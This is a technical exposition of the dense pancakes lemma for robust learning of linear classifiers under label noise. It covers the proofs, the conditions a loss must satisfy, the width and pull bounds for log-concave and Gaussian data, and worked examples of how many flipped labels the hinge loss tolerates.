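Suppose, for contradiction, that ŵ misclassifies (x, y), so that y(u·x) ≤ 0. Then every clean training example in its pancake has pᵢ ≤ τ ≤ γ/2. Since ‖ŵ‖ ≤ 1/γ, it follows that zᵢ = yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) = ‖ŵ‖pᵢ is at most 1/2. The hinge loss has slope −1 there, so each of these examples contributes to the gradient with full weight, even if ŵ classifies it correctly.

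Write P = Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ for the total pull of all n examples, where sᵢ is the strength of example i. The component of P along u\* has three parts:

- Each neighbour in the pancake contributes mᵢ ≥ γ, which gives at least γ(1 − η)ρn in total.
- Every other clean example contributes sᵢmᵢ, which is never negative.
- The corrupted examples together contribute no less than −S(O).

Adding these up gives

P·u\* ≥ γ(1 − η)ρn − S(O) > 0,

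because γ is at least √(γ² − τ²). If ŵ is shorter than 1/γ, it can move freely in every direction, and at a minimum the total pull must be zero. A positive component along u\* contradicts this.

The hinge loss has a corner at z = 1, where its slope jumps from −1 to 0. Examples exactly on the corner can pull with any strength between 0 and 1, and at a minimum the pulls balance for some choice of these strengths. Shen's proof treats these choices explicitly. The argument holds for all of them, because the neighbours have z ≤ 1/2 and so are not on the corner, and the other two bounds hold for any strengths in that range. The vector ŵ = 0 has no direction and hence no pancakes, but every clean example pulls with full strength there, so the same sum shows that it is not a minimum.

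### When the norm limit binds

If ŵ has length exactly 1/γ, it sits on the surface of the ball of permitted weight vectors, and the pulls no longer need to cancel. It is enough that the total pull points straight out of the ball:

P = λu, with λ ≥ 0.

If P had a component along the surface, moving ŵ in that direction would lower the loss. If P pointed inwards, shortening ŵ would lower it. λ is the multiplier of the norm constraint in the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems.

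The inequality P·u\* > 0 still holds, since its derivation did not depend on the length of ŵ being below the limit. It no longer contradicts optimality, but it does give information about the angle between the learned and the correct direction. Substituting P = λu yields

λ(u·u\*) > 0.

Since λ cannot be negative, u·u\* must be positive, so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Talwar's proof uses only the fact that P is a multiple of u. It omits this step, which the rest of the argument needs and Shen supplies.

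Let a = u·u\*, which now lies strictly between 0 and 1. (If a were 1, the learned classifier would be the correct one and could not misclassify x.) Remove from u\* its component along u and scale the remainder to length 1:

r = (u\* − au) / √(1 − a²).

This direction runs along the surface of the ball from the learned vector towards the correct one. It is perpendicular to u, so P·r = λ(u·r) = 0. The contradiction comes from showing that P·r is nevertheless positive. Every example satisfies

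yᵢ(xᵢ·r) = (mᵢ − apᵢ) / √(1 − a²).

For the neighbours in the pancake, mᵢ ≥ γ and pᵢ ≤ τ. Since a is positive, each of them contributes at least

(γ − aτ) / √(1 − a²) ≥ √(γ² − τ²).

The last inequality holds because, after squaring both sides and multiplying by 1 − a², the difference between the left and right sides is (τ − aγ)², which is never negative. The bound is tight at a = τ/γ, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees when τ = γ/2.

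None of the other clean examples pull the wrong way. Only an example with a negative component along r could do so, and for such an example apᵢ > mᵢ ≥ γ, so pᵢ > γ/a > γ. Since ŵ has length 1/γ, this gives zᵢ > 1. The classifier therefore already gets the example right by a wide enough distance that the hinge loss is flat, and the example does not pull at all.

The corrupted examples again contribute no less than −S(O). In total,

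P·r ≥ (1 − η)ρn · √(γ² − τ²) − S(O) > 0,

which contradicts P·r = 0 and completes the proof.

If the angle were obtuse, the bounds for the neighbours and for the other clean examples would both fail. Suppose γ = 0.1 and a = −0.5, and take a clean example with m = 0.1 and p = −0.8, which is far on the wrong side of the learned hyperplane. Its component along r is (0.1 − 0.4)/0.87 = −0.35, so a pancake of such examples would pull away from the correct direction. Talwar treats u = −u\* as a separate case, but it cannot arise once the angle is known to be acute.

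The proof shows slightly more than correct classification. It uses the assumption that an example is misclassified only to conclude that its neighbours have pᵢ ≤ γ/2. If τ = γ/4, the same conclusion follows for any example with y(u·x) ≤ γ/4. So if the inequality holds with 0.87γ in place of the square root, every example with a dense pancake lies more than γ/4 on the correct side of the learned hyperplane.

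### The lemma on the four-point data

Long and Servedio's four-point example shows how close the lemma comes to the true breaking point. With γ = 0.01, a sample of 4,000 examples has 1,000 at the large-margin point (1, 0), 1,000 at the puller (0.01, 0.05) and 2,000 at the penalisers (0.01, −0.01). If an adversary flips k of the labels at (1, 0), the k corresponding arrows all have length 1 and the same direction, so S(O) = k.

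The penalisers coincide, so even with τ = 0 the pancake of a penaliser holds all 2,000 of them in every direction. The lemma guarantees that the hinge minimiser classifies them correctly if

2,000 × 0.01 = 20 > k.

In fact, the minimiser starts to misclassify them when k exceeds 24, or 0.6% of all labels. The difference comes from the puller. At the wrong solution (1, 19.8), the puller is at the corner of the hinge loss, and 0.4 of its full strength balances the vertical pull of the penalisers. This adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 4 to the pull along u\*. The lemma omits this contribution because it counts no pull from clean examples outside the pancake.

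The minimiser fails in this example because all the false labels pull in the same direction, even though the pancakes are very dense, with half of the data in a single one. If the flipped examples pointed in many different directions, their linear sum norm would be much smaller, and the same 20 units of clean pull would offset more of them.

### What the loss function must satisfy

The proof uses four properties of the loss φ. Talwar calls a loss with these properties L-admissible and replaces S(O) in the lemma with L·S(O).

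| Property of φ | Its use in the proof |
|---|---|
| It never increases with z | Clean examples never pull away from u\* |
| Its slope is never steeper than −L | The corrupted examples pull by at most L·S(O) |
| Its slope is −1 or steeper for z ≤ 1/2 | Every neighbour in the pancake pulls with strength at least 1 |
| It is flat for z ≥ 1 | Clean examples well on the correct side do not pull against u\* when the norm limit binds |

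The hinge loss is 1-admissible. It keeps its full slope up to z = 1, so the lemma holds for any τ below γ, although the square root shrinks to zero as τ approaches γ. The stricter limit of γ/2 lets the lemma also cover losses that level off gradually between z = 1/2 and z = 1. One example equals 3/4 − z below 1/2, (1 − z)² from 1/2 to 1, and 0 above 1. This loss has no corners and is also 1-admissible.

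The squared hinge loss meets every requirement except a moderate L. Its slope at the worst possible score, z = −1/γ, is −2(1 + 1/γ), or about −200 for γ = 0.01, so the linear sum norm of the corrupted examples would have to be about 200 times smaller than under the hinge loss.

The logistic loss lacks flatness because its slope approaches zero as z grows but never reaches it. Correctly labelled examples that the classifier already gets right therefore still pull slightly. Let γ = 0.1 and a = 0.9, with the norm limit binding. A neighbour with m = 0.1 and p = 0 has a component of 0.23 along r and pulls with strength 0.5, so it contributes 0.115. A correctly labelled example with m = 0.1 and p = 0.2 has z = 2 and a component of −0.18. It contributes nothing under the hinge loss, but under the logistic loss it pulls with strength 0.12 and contributes −0.022, so six such examples outweigh the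 neighbour.

Talwar's remedy is to make the logistic loss constant from z = 1 onward, which leaves it convex. The loss must also be multiplied by about 2.65 so that its slope at z = 1/2 is −1. This scaling does not change the minimiser, but it makes L equal to 2.65. A reviewer of Talwar's paper considered the flat part essential to the proof and listed the exclusion of ordinary logistic loss as a weakness. However, this limit of the proof does not show that logistic regression fails on such data.

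A loss that never levels off can fail even when every label is correct. In Long and Servedio's counterexample to the unhinged loss, the misclassified half of the data lies at one point, so its pancake is dense in every direction. But another quarter of the data, already far on the correct side, still contributes to the gradient in the opposite direction.

The limit on the length of ŵ matters for the same reason. The flat part of the hinge loss begins at distance γ from the learned hyperplane only if ŵ can have length 1/γ. If the limit is much tighter, no example reaches the flat part, so Talwar lets the learner set its γ below the true margin of the data, but not above it.

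### Approximate minimisers and non-convex losses

Training software stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one. The lemma still holds there if the total pull P is close enough to its ideal value (zero inside the ball, λu on the surface). If P differs from that value by a vector of length at most δ, each of the two contradictions still holds when the clean side of the inequality exceeds the corrupted side by more than δ. In the four-point example with 10 flipped labels, the two sides are 20 and 10, so any solution where P is less than 10 from its ideal value classifies the penalisers correctly.

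The leftover pull may not be small even when the hinge loss is nearly minimal, because the pull can jump when an example crosses the corner at z = 1. Talwar therefore states this extension for methods such as stochastic gradient descent on a smooth admissible loss.

The four properties do not include convexity. Convexity ensures that descent finds a global minimum, but the proof uses only the balance of pulls, which also holds at a local minimum. A non-convex admissible loss is therefore acceptable if the optimiser reaches a point where the balance holds. Another reviewer noted that the usual definition of a subderivative does not apply to non-convex functions, so the definition of admissibility needs a more general notion of slope.

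However, the loss can depart only slightly from convexity. It must keep falling with a slope of −1 or steeper however negative z becomes. The losses behind BrownBoost and RobustBoost don't meet this condition, because they reduce the weight of examples that stay badly misclassified. If the classifier put a whole pancake of clean examples deep on the wrong side, such a loss could give them all almost no weight, and the argument that they outweigh the mislabelled examples would fail.

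### Other constraints and more than two classes

The choice of r depends on the shape of the constraint. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, study classifiers that use only s of the d features. Their learner limits both the length of the weight vector and the sum of its absolute weights. When both limits bind, the total pull can be any combination of the two outward directions, so a vector perpendicular to ŵ need not be perpendicular to the pull. They therefore take r to be the correct vector minus a multiple of ŵ, chosen so that r is perpendicular to the pull. The learner does not need to compute r, because the contradiction only requires that it exists.

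*Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) extends the argument to k classes. The classifier has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score, so a false label can pull an example towards any of k − 1 wrong classes. A pancake here contains only examples with the same label that are within τ of each other in all k of the classifier's directions. The proof follows the two-class version, with one contradiction along the correct weight vector and another along its component perpendicular to the learned one.

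### Balancing pulls compared with bounding the loss

Most guarantees for surrogate losses instead compare the minimiser's total loss with that of the best classifier. Ben-David and colleagues derive their bound of (1 + 1/γ)ν this way.

Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, apply the same idea to gradient descent. Since a misclassified example has a loss of at least φ(0), the error rate is at most the average loss divided by φ(0). Gradient descent reaches an average loss close to that of the best classifier, scaled to any chosen length V. For inputs of length at most 1, a loss with φ(0) ≤ 1 and slope no steeper than −L, that average is at most the sum of

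- (1 + LV)·OPT, for the examples that the best classifier gets wrong
- the share of examples within γ of its hyperplane
- φ(Vγ), for all the rest.

When the data have margin γ, the second term is zero. The third term is small only if V is somewhat larger than 1/γ, which makes the first term about OPT/γ.

The factor 1/γ enters because the correct classifier has a high loss on mislabelled examples. Suppose that γ = 0.03 and an adversary flips 5% of the labels, all on examples at distance 0.06 from the correct hyperplane. In the support vector machine's scaling, each of these examples has z = −2 under the correct classifier and a hinge loss of 3. The average loss is 0.15, so comparing total losses shows only that the noisy error is at most 15%, three times the noise rate. A better optimiser cannot improve this figure, because the loss is high even for the correct classifier.

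Talwar's argument depends on the combined pull of the mislabelled examples on the classifier, meaning the size of their summed loss gradients, rather than on how high their loss is. A mislabelled example that the classifier gets right has a hinge loss of at least 1, so ten thousand of them can raise the total loss by tens of thousands. If they point in different directions, though, their gradients largely cancel and their combined pull is small. Shen applies this idea to reweighted losses. An earlier algorithm by Awasthi, Balcan and Long chose weights that limit the loss of corrupted examples, whereas Shen uses such weights to limit their combined pull.

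The comparison of totals needs only a margin, and it still gives a bound when many examples are isolated. The lemma gives no guarantee for an isolated example, and it gives no guarantee for any example if S(O) exceeds the pull of the densest pancake.

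## What the margin, isotropy and log-concavity each contribute

The dense pancakes lemma compares how strongly correctly labelled neighbours and mislabelled examples pull. Both pulls depend on how widely the data spread in each direction. If the variance is at most 1/d in every direction, most projections are at most of order 1/√d, so the pancakes can be thin and the mislabelled examples cannot all pull the same way. Log-concavity limits the rare projections that are much larger. The margin determines how thick a pancake may be and how strongly each neighbour in it pulls.

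### How thick a pancake must be

Take Gaussian inputs centred at the origin with variance 1/d in each direction, and any unit vector w. The projection w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, and a standard tail bound gives

P( |w·x| > √(2 ln(1/β)/d) ) ≤ β.

All but a fraction β of the examples therefore land within √(2 ln(1/β)/d) of zero. Multiplying a position by its label can only reflect it about zero, so the label-signed positions stay in the same interval. Any two of them are at most

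τ = 2√(2 ln(1/β)/d)

apart, and a pancake of this width around any one of them contains all the others. This is Talwar's result for Gaussian data, with ρ = 1 − β.

Log-concave distributions can have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Shen uses the bound P(|w·x| > t/√d) ≤ e^(1−t), which gives τ = 4 ln(1/β)/√d for β below 1/3. This τ grows with ln(1/β) instead of √ln(1/β), and a sharper proof could not recover the square root for all log-concave data. For a two-sided exponential distribution with variance 1/d, the probability of an absolute value above t/√d is exactly e^(−√2·t), so the interval that holds all but a fraction β has half-width ln(1/β)/√(2d). Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, makes the same comparison using moments. At variance 1, the average eighth power is 2,520 for the two-sided exponential and 105 for the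 Gaussian. Talwar notes that the square root still holds for strongly log-concave densities, whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as that of some fixed Gaussian.

If only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the share beyond t/√d by 1/t², and the width becomes 2/√(βd). The table gives the three widths in units of 1/√d.

| Share of isolated examples, β | Variance bound only | Log-concave | Gaussian |
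|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 18 | 6.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 37 | 8.6 |
| 0.0001% | 2,000 | 55 | 10.5 |

Log-concavity hardly improves the bound at β = 1%, but it matters a great deal when the target error is small.

These widths are larger than necessary, because they put nearly the whole distribution into each pancake, while the lemma allows a smaller constant ρ. Half of a Gaussian distribution lies within 0.67/√d of its centre, and 99% lies within 2.58/√d. A width of 3.25/√d is therefore enough for 99% of the examples to have pancakes that hold half the data. The width must still grow as β shrinks, because a pancake around an example in the tail must extend to the bulk of the data.

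### The margin this requires

The lemma allows a width of at most γ/2. Substituting the widths above gives

γ ≥ 8 ln(1/β)/√d for log-concave data, and γ ≥ 4√(2 ln(1/β)/d) for Gaussian data.

For a given margin, the smallest β that the argument can guarantee under these conditions is e^(−γ√d/8) for log-concave data and e^(−γ²d/32) for Gaussian data. With d = 10,000 and γ = 0.2, the guaranteed clean error is 8% for log-concave data and about four in a million for Gaussian data.

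Li calls this dependence a chicken-and-egg problem, because the margin is a property of the data while the learner chooses the target error. Shen also considers the logarithm unnatural, and expects that a margin of order 1/√d would suffice if an active-learning procedure called the method repeatedly with a constant target error. Li proves that a learner that verifies pancake density from the data's moments can reach error ε only if it uses moments of order at least ln(1/ε), which makes the computation much slower, or if the margin is of order at least √(ln(1/ε)/d). Plain hinge-loss minimisation does not verify density, so Li's result leaves open whether it needs the logarithm.

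### Isotropic classes with a gap between them

A single isotropic log-concave distribution has no margin when the decision boundary passes through its centre. The margin and isotropic log-concavity conditions are compatible if each class is isotropic around its own centre and the centres lie away from the boundary.

With a margin, every log-concave component has a single label. The region where a log-concave density is positive is convex, so a component with examples on both sides of the boundary would also have examples inside the margin.

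Shen works out how far the centres must be from the boundary. If a component's centre is at distance ζ, the exponential tail bound implies that an example lies more than ζ/4 from the centre along w\* with probability at most e^(1−ζ√d/4). If ζ is somewhat above 4 ln(n/δ)/√d, then with probability at least 1 − δ none of n clean examples lies that far from its centre, and the sample has a margin of 3ζ/4.

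Gaussian classes can be closer together. Suppose d = 10,000, there are a million examples, and each class's centre lies 0.19 from the boundary. To come within 0.13 of the boundary, an example would have to fall six standard deviations from its centre towards the boundary, and the chance that any of the million does so is about 0.1%. A margin of 0.13 is just above the 0.12 required for β = 1% in the Gaussian column. The two classes then resemble spheres of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.38 apart. There is still a gap between the examples because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given plane through its centre.

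A few clean examples may violate the margin. Talwar counts them as corrupted, so if they make up a fraction α of the clean data, the noise rate to tolerate rises from η to η + α and the bound on the clean error rises from β to α + β.

### Shifts, mixtures and small changes

Moving a class away from the origin shifts the positions of all its members by the same amount, so every pancake within the class keeps its contents. Talwar states that translation never affects the condition. This is exact only among examples with the same label, because the positions include the label's sign, but each component has only one label when there is a margin. A linear map that stretches distances by at most a factor of c widens the pancakes by at most the same factor.

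Mixing components can lower the density. If k equally common components each have ρ-dense pancakes, an example's neighbours within its own component make up at least ρ/k of the mixture, and other components can only add to this share. Two equally common Gaussian classes therefore have ρ of about 1/2. If each class consists of ten clusters, the guaranteed ρ is about 1/20, and the clean pull in the lemma falls by the same factor of ten. When the components differ in size, the smallest one determines the guarantee.

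The condition also holds, with weaker parameters, after small changes to the distribution. If a fraction β′ of the clean data comes from an unrelated source, ρ falls by at most β′ and the share of isolated examples rises by at most β′. If instead every example moves, by an average distance Δ, at most a fraction β′ of them move farther than Δ/β′, so the same bounds hold if the pancakes are widened by 2Δ/β′.

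### From the distribution to a sample

The lemma counts neighbours in the training sample, so the sample must have dense pancakes too. If an example's pancake in a given direction holds a fraction ρ of the distribution, then by a Chernoff bound, the probability that fewer than ρn/2 of n random examples land in it is at most e^(−ρn/8). By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than a fraction β′ of new examples have such a pancake with fewer than ρn/2 sample points in it is at most e^(−ρn/8)/β′.

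There are infinitely many directions, but a finite set of them is enough. Moving w by τ′/2 changes the distance between two label-signed positions by at most τ′, because the inputs have length at most 1. A set of (1 + 4/τ′)^d directions comes that close to every unit vector. Adding up the failure probabilities over this set shows that the sample has the required pancakes with probability at least 1 − δ if

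n ≥ (8/ρ) · [ d ln(1 + 4/τ′) + ln(1/β′) + ln(1/δ) ].

The width is then τ + τ′, the density is ρ/2, and the isolated share is β + β′. The resulting bound is Shen's form of Talwar's bound, except for a constant inside the first logarithm.

For d = 10,000, ρ = 1/2 and τ′ = 0.06, the requirement is about 675,000 examples, or 67 per feature. Nearly all of these are needed to cover the directions, and reducing β′ from 1% to one in a million adds only about 150. Zeng and Shen need the condition only for the directions that a sparse classifier can take, which are easier to cover.

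### What limits the pull of flipped examples

An adversary who flips m = ηn labels will choose examples that pull in a common direction. Variance alone already limits how well this works. For any unit vector v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ |v·xᵢ| ≤ √m · √( Σ (v·xᵢ)² ),

where both sums run over the flipped examples. The sum of squares is no larger than the same sum over the whole sample. If the average of (v·x)² over the sample is at most 2/d in every direction, then

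S(O) ≤ n√(2η/d).

Shen uses this inequality to control reweighted examples, but it also holds for flipped labels. With a million examples, d = 10,000 and η = 5%, it limits the pull of the 50,000 flipped examples to about 3,200. If they were unit vectors all pointing the same way, their pull would be 50,000.

The factor 1/√d in this bound makes a constant noise rate possible. When the margin is a constant multiple of 1/√d, the clean pull in the lemma is also proportional to n/√d, so the dimension cancels from the comparison. Log-concavity isn't needed for this step.

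What log-concavity adds is a better bound when η is small. Talwar takes it from Adamczak, Litvak and colleagues (2009), in *Quantitative estimates of the convergence of the empirical covariance matrix*, who studied random matrices with log-concave columns. For n independent examples from a centred log-concave distribution with variance 1/d in each direction, with high probability every choice of m examples satisfies

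S(O) ≤ C · ( √m + m ln(2n/m)/√d ),

where C is an absolute constant. The bound holds for any labels, because the matrix norm they control allows the columns to be added with any signs.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Fix a direction v and a set of m examples. For log-concave data there is a constant ψ such that exp(√d·|v·x|/ψ) has an average of at most 2. By Markov's inequality, the sum of √d·|v·xᵢ| over the set then exceeds ψL with probability at most 2^m·e^(−L). The adversary has at most (en/m)^m sets to choose from, and checking 5^d directions determines the length of any vector to within a factor of two. The probability that some set exceeds the limit in some direction is therefore at most

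5^d · (2en/m)^m · e^(−L).

Setting L = 3d + m ln(2en/m) makes this smaller than e^(−d). No choice of m examples then has a sum longer than 2ψL/√d, which is of order √d + m ln(2n/m)/√d. Because large sums are exponentially unlikely, letting the adversary choose among many sets increases the bound by at most a logarithmic factor. Adamczak and colleagues use a finer argument to replace √d with √m when m is smaller than d.

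The term √m is unavoidable because it is the length of a sum of m perpendicular unit vectors. The other term is larger once the flipped examples outnumber the dimensions. Adamczak and colleagues use the two-sided exponential distribution to show that its logarithm is also necessary in general. Under that distribution, an adversary who picks the m examples with the largest projections along one axis gets a total projection of about m(1 + ln(n/m))/√(2d). Randomly chosen examples are just a random sample of size m, so n/m becomes 1 and the logarithmic factor is only a constant.

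With 50,000 flips among a million examples, the expression in brackets is about 2,070 before multiplying by C, not much below the 3,200 from variance alone. With 1,000 flips, it is 108, compared with 447 from variance alone. As with density, log-concavity helps most with rare events.

The theorem assumes n ≤ e^√d, which is about 10⁴³ for d = 10,000. Talwar notes that this restriction is unnecessary when the inputs have bounded length.

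Talwar's extension to mixtures needs a small correction. The proof moves all the components to a common centre and treats the result as log-concave, but Li points out that mixtures of log-concave distributions are generally not log-concave. For example, mixing a narrow and a wide Gaussian with the same centre gives a density whose logarithm falls steeply and then levels off, so it is not concave. The extension still holds if we apply the bound to each component separately and add the results. This multiplies the √m term by at most √k and leaves the other term unchanged.

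### The cost of class centres and offsets

When the class centres are non-zero, flipped examples from the same class share a common component. This adds at most mμ to S(O) if every centre has norm at most μ. The addition is moderate when μ is a small multiple of the margin, so Shen's theorem assumes μ ≤ 2γ. The centres must therefore be far enough from the boundary to create a gap, but not displaced much in directions unrelated to the label.

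Raw word counts can violate this condition. They are never negative, so all message vectors point partly in the same direction, and if an adversary relabels only spam, the vectors of the relabeled messages reinforce one another. Subtracting the average message vector from every input removes the part that both classes share.

The constant feature that represents an offset has the same effect. If it equals 1 and the adversary flips m labels of the same class, it alone contributes a pull of m. Talwar sets it to μ, which reduces this pull to mμ. An offset b then requires a weight of b/μ, which stays within the learner's norm limit, up to a constant factor, if |b| is at most μ/γ.

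### Data that violate the conditions

The pancakes around a small, isolated subgroup contain little data. Suppose that 2% of all messages, counting both legitimate mail and spam, are in a language that no other message uses, and that the adversary can flip 5% of all labels. In a direction that separates these messages from the rest, their pancakes hold at most 2% of the data, so the adversary can flip every label in them. The lemma can still bound the overall clean error if these messages count towards β. But a classifier with a clean error of 3% could still misclassify every message in that language. Adhikari and Zeng, who allow components of unequal size, likewise find that the component weights limit the noise rate their method can tolerate.

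Better algorithms cannot fully remove this limit. Li shows that under malicious noise, on some log-concave mixtures with a margin, no learner can guarantee a clean error below η/(2(1 − η)), or 2.6% at η = 5%. The proof uses two labellings that the adversary can make indistinguishable. If the components are equally common and the margin is strict, such a pair exists only when the mixture has at least (1 − η)/η components, or 19 at η = 5%. The component whose label differs therefore makes up about as small a share of the data as the noise.

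A few dominant feature directions cause a different problem by widening the pancakes. If the largest variance in any direction is s², then s replaces 1/√d in the pancake width, and Adamczak and colleagues show that their bound on the pull grows in proportion to s. A direction with 1% of the total variance has s = 0.1, however many features there are. For β = 1%, the Gaussian formula then gives a required margin of 1.2, which is impossible for inputs of length 1. Even with narrower pancakes that hold only half the data, the required margin would be 0.65.

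Rescaling can help if the dominant direction is unrelated to the label, because shrinking the data along a direction perpendicular to w\* reduces the variance there without reducing the margin. An adversary who changes only labels cannot hide the dominant direction, because it is visible in the inputs. However, the learner does not know w\* in advance, and shrinking a direction that carries information about the label reduces the margin as well.

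Heavy tails make both conditions harder to meet. Adhikari and Zeng replace log-concavity with a bound σ² on each cluster's variance in every direction. The margin they require for k classes and target error ε grows from order σ ln(k/ε) to order σ√(k/ε), while the sample size stays the same. Their guarantee is for an algorithm that clusters the data and removes suspicious examples before minimising the hinge loss, so it does not apply directly to an ordinary support vector machine.

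Very long inputs are harmful on their own, because a single example with a flipped label can pull on the classifier with a strength equal to the input's length. Dividing the whole data set by the length of its longest input does not solve the problem, because it also shrinks the margin of every other input. Dividing each input by its own length keeps it on the same side of any hyperplane through the origin but changes its distance from the hyperplane, so the margin has to be checked again.

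Long and Servedio's four-point data set has dense pancakes, but its flipped long vectors all pull in the same direction. Random flips at rate η make about ηn/4 of these vectors pull against the correct classifier. The penalisers' pancake pulls with a strength of about γn/2, so the lemma's condition fails once η exceeds about 2γ. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports the same imbalance in an experiment with the logistic loss on the many-feature version of the data set. After 100 rounds of boosting, the mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers had weights close to the maximum, each penaliser had only a small weight, and the classifier misclassified about half of the penalisers.

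## How many flipped labels are tolerated, with a worked example

Talwar combines the dense pancakes lemma with the bounds on pancake width and on the pull of flipped examples to prove a theorem for adversarial label noise.

### The theorem for adversarial label noise

The theorem makes three assumptions about the clean data:

- The inputs have length at most 1 and come from a mixture of a fixed number of equally common log-concave components.
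- Each component has a mean of norm at most μ and a variance of at most 1/d in every direction.
- A hyperplane through the origin separates the two labels with margin γ ≥ C ln(1/β)/√d, where β is the target error and C is an absolute constant.

The adversary may flip any fraction η of the labels, as long as η is at most a constant times

min( 1/3, γ/(2μ), γ√d / ln(γ√d) ).

The learner minimises the hinge loss, or another admissible loss, over weight vectors of length at most 1/γ. With high probability, its clean error is then at most β. The sample size must be at least of order d ln(1/γ) + ln(1/β), and its logarithm must be at most of order √d. If β is a power of 1/d, the required margin is of order (ln d)/√d. Talwar first presents the result in this form.

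The 1/d bound in the printed theorem must apply to the variance around each component's own mean, as it does in Shen's version of the assumptions. The printed version instead bounds the average of (v·x)², measured from the origin, in every direction v. That bound cannot hold at the margins in question, because (w\*·x)² is at least γ² for every clean example when w\* has length 1, and γ² is larger than 1/d.

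Each term in the minimum limits a different effect of the flips. The 1/3 keeps most labels correct. The second term, γ/(2μ), limits the pull from the component means, which can be as large as ηnμ, while each clean neighbour may contribute only about γ. Each component mean lies at least γ from the boundary, so μ is at least γ and this term never exceeds 1/2. It is small when the means are long but mostly point in directions unrelated to the label.

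The third term covers the spread of the data around those means. An adversary who picks the most extreme examples gets a pull of order ηn ln(2/η)/√d from the spread. This pull must stay below the clean pull, which is of order γn. Since η ln(2/η) is at most 0.74, this holds for every η once γ√d is larger than some constant. The printed term behaves the same way, because K/ln K is at least e = 2.72 for every K above 1. So at the margins the theorem requires, the third term does not reduce the tolerated rate below a constant, and the ratio γ/μ matters most.

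The constant in front of the minimum is unspecified, and it must depend on the number of components. With ten equally common components, flipping 10% of the labels can mislabel an entire component, although 10% is well below 1/3.

Shen's theorem for a related algorithm, which reweights the hinge loss to resist malicious noise, does have explicit constants. It allows a noise rate of 2⁻³², about one example in four billion, and requires a margin of 16 ln(2/ε)/√d, where ε is the target error and d is the number of features. For a target error of 1%, a margin of 0.12 is large enough only if the data have at least about 500,000 features. These constants are loose because Shen made little effort to optimise them, so they don't indicate how well the algorithm performs.

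### Random and bounded noise

For random classification noise, Talwar replaces the third term with γ√d, because randomly chosen examples are no more extreme than the rest. The other two terms and the bound on the clean error stay the same. Since the third term is not the limiting one at the required margin, the theorem's guarantee is only slightly stronger for random flips than for adversarial ones.

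Bounded noise is a special case of adversarial label noise, so the same theorem applies and the clean error is again at most β.

### Two Gaussian classes in 10,000 dimensions

An example with two Gaussian classes avoids the unspecified constants, because every quantity in the lemma can be calculated. Let d = 10,000, and let the classes be equally common, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. Their centres lie at 0.15 and −0.15 along w\*, so the correct boundary passes through the origin, halfway between them. A typical input has length 1.01.

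Multiplying each input by its correct label puts both classes in a single Gaussian cluster, centred 0.15 from the origin along w\*. The distance of a clean example from the boundary is therefore Gaussian with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.01. Only 0.13% of examples are closer than 0.12, which is three standard deviations below the mean. If we count these as corrupted, the rest have margin γ = 0.12.

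In any other direction, at an angle θ to w\*, the label-signed positions are Gaussian with mean 0.15 cos θ and the same standard deviation. 99.7% of them lie within 0.03 of the mean, so any two of that 99.7% are at most 0.06 apart. With τ = 0.06, which equals γ/2, the dense pancakes condition holds with ρ = 0.997 and β = 0.003.

Each clean neighbour contributes at least √(0.12² − 0.06²) = 0.104. If the adversary takes all its flips from the pancake, (ρ − η)n clean neighbours remain. On the other side, the flipped examples pull hardest along −w\* if the adversary picks those farthest from the boundary. Their pull is then n times

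0.15η + 0.01 φ(z),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z is the point that a fraction η of that distribution exceeds. The first part comes from the class centres, and the second is the gain from choosing extreme examples. No other direction gives a larger sum, because the centres contribute less there and the spread contributes the same. After division by n, the lemma's condition is

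(0.997 − η) · 0.104 > 0.15η + 0.01 φ(z).

| Share of labels flipped | Clean pull | Corrupted pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0932 | 0.0168 |
| 30% | 0.0724 | 0.0485 |
| 39% | 0.0631 | 0.0623 |
| 40% | 0.0620 | 0.0639 |

The two sides are equal at η = 39.3%. Subtracting 0.13 percentage points for the examples inside the margin leaves about 39% of the labels that the adversary can flip. The clean error is still at most 0.4% (0.27% for isolated examples plus 0.13% for those inside the margin).

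For random flips, a fraction 1 − η of the examples in each pancake keep their correct labels, and the term with φ(z) disappears. The condition becomes 0.997(1 − η) · 0.104 > 0.15η, which holds for η up to 41%. Bounded noise has the same threshold in this example, because every example keeps its label with probability at least 1 − η, and the flips have the largest effect when every flipping probability equals η, which is random noise.

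These figures assume a sample large enough to match the distribution closely. With a million examples, the spread contributes at most 0.011√η by a standard bound on Gaussian matrices, whichever labels the adversary flips. Using this bound instead of 0.01 φ(z) lowers the threshold to about 38%, not counting a small loss in the density of the pancakes.

### What the threshold means

The lemma's guarantee ends at these rates, but the support vector machine does not necessarily fail there. With random flips and unlimited data, the folded cluster and its flipped copy are both symmetric around the axis through w\*, so the average loss is lowest at a vector on that axis. At w = 0, the loss falls in the direction of w\* at a rate of 0.15(1 − 2η), which is positive for every noise rate η below 50%, so the minimiser points exactly along w\* at all of those rates.

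A guarantee on predictions also does not imply that the weights are right. Suppose the adversary picks a direction v perpendicular to w\* and flips the 39% of examples whose label-signed components along v are largest. Solving the optimality conditions for unlimited data gives a minimiser tilted about 42 degrees from w\*. The centre of the folded cluster is then 0.15 cos 42° = 0.11 from the learned hyperplane, which is still eleven standard deviations, so practically every clean example is on the correct side. Anyone who reads the weights to see which features matter would be misled, even though the classifier's predictions are almost perfect.

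The tolerated rate of flipped labels depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. In the table, the standard deviation is fixed at 0.01 and the pancake width at 0.06, while the centres vary. The clean error is at most 0.4% in every row. The first row relies on the hinge loss allowing any τ below γ.

| Distance of each centre from the boundary | Margin | Adversarial flips | Random flips |
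|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 39% | 41% |
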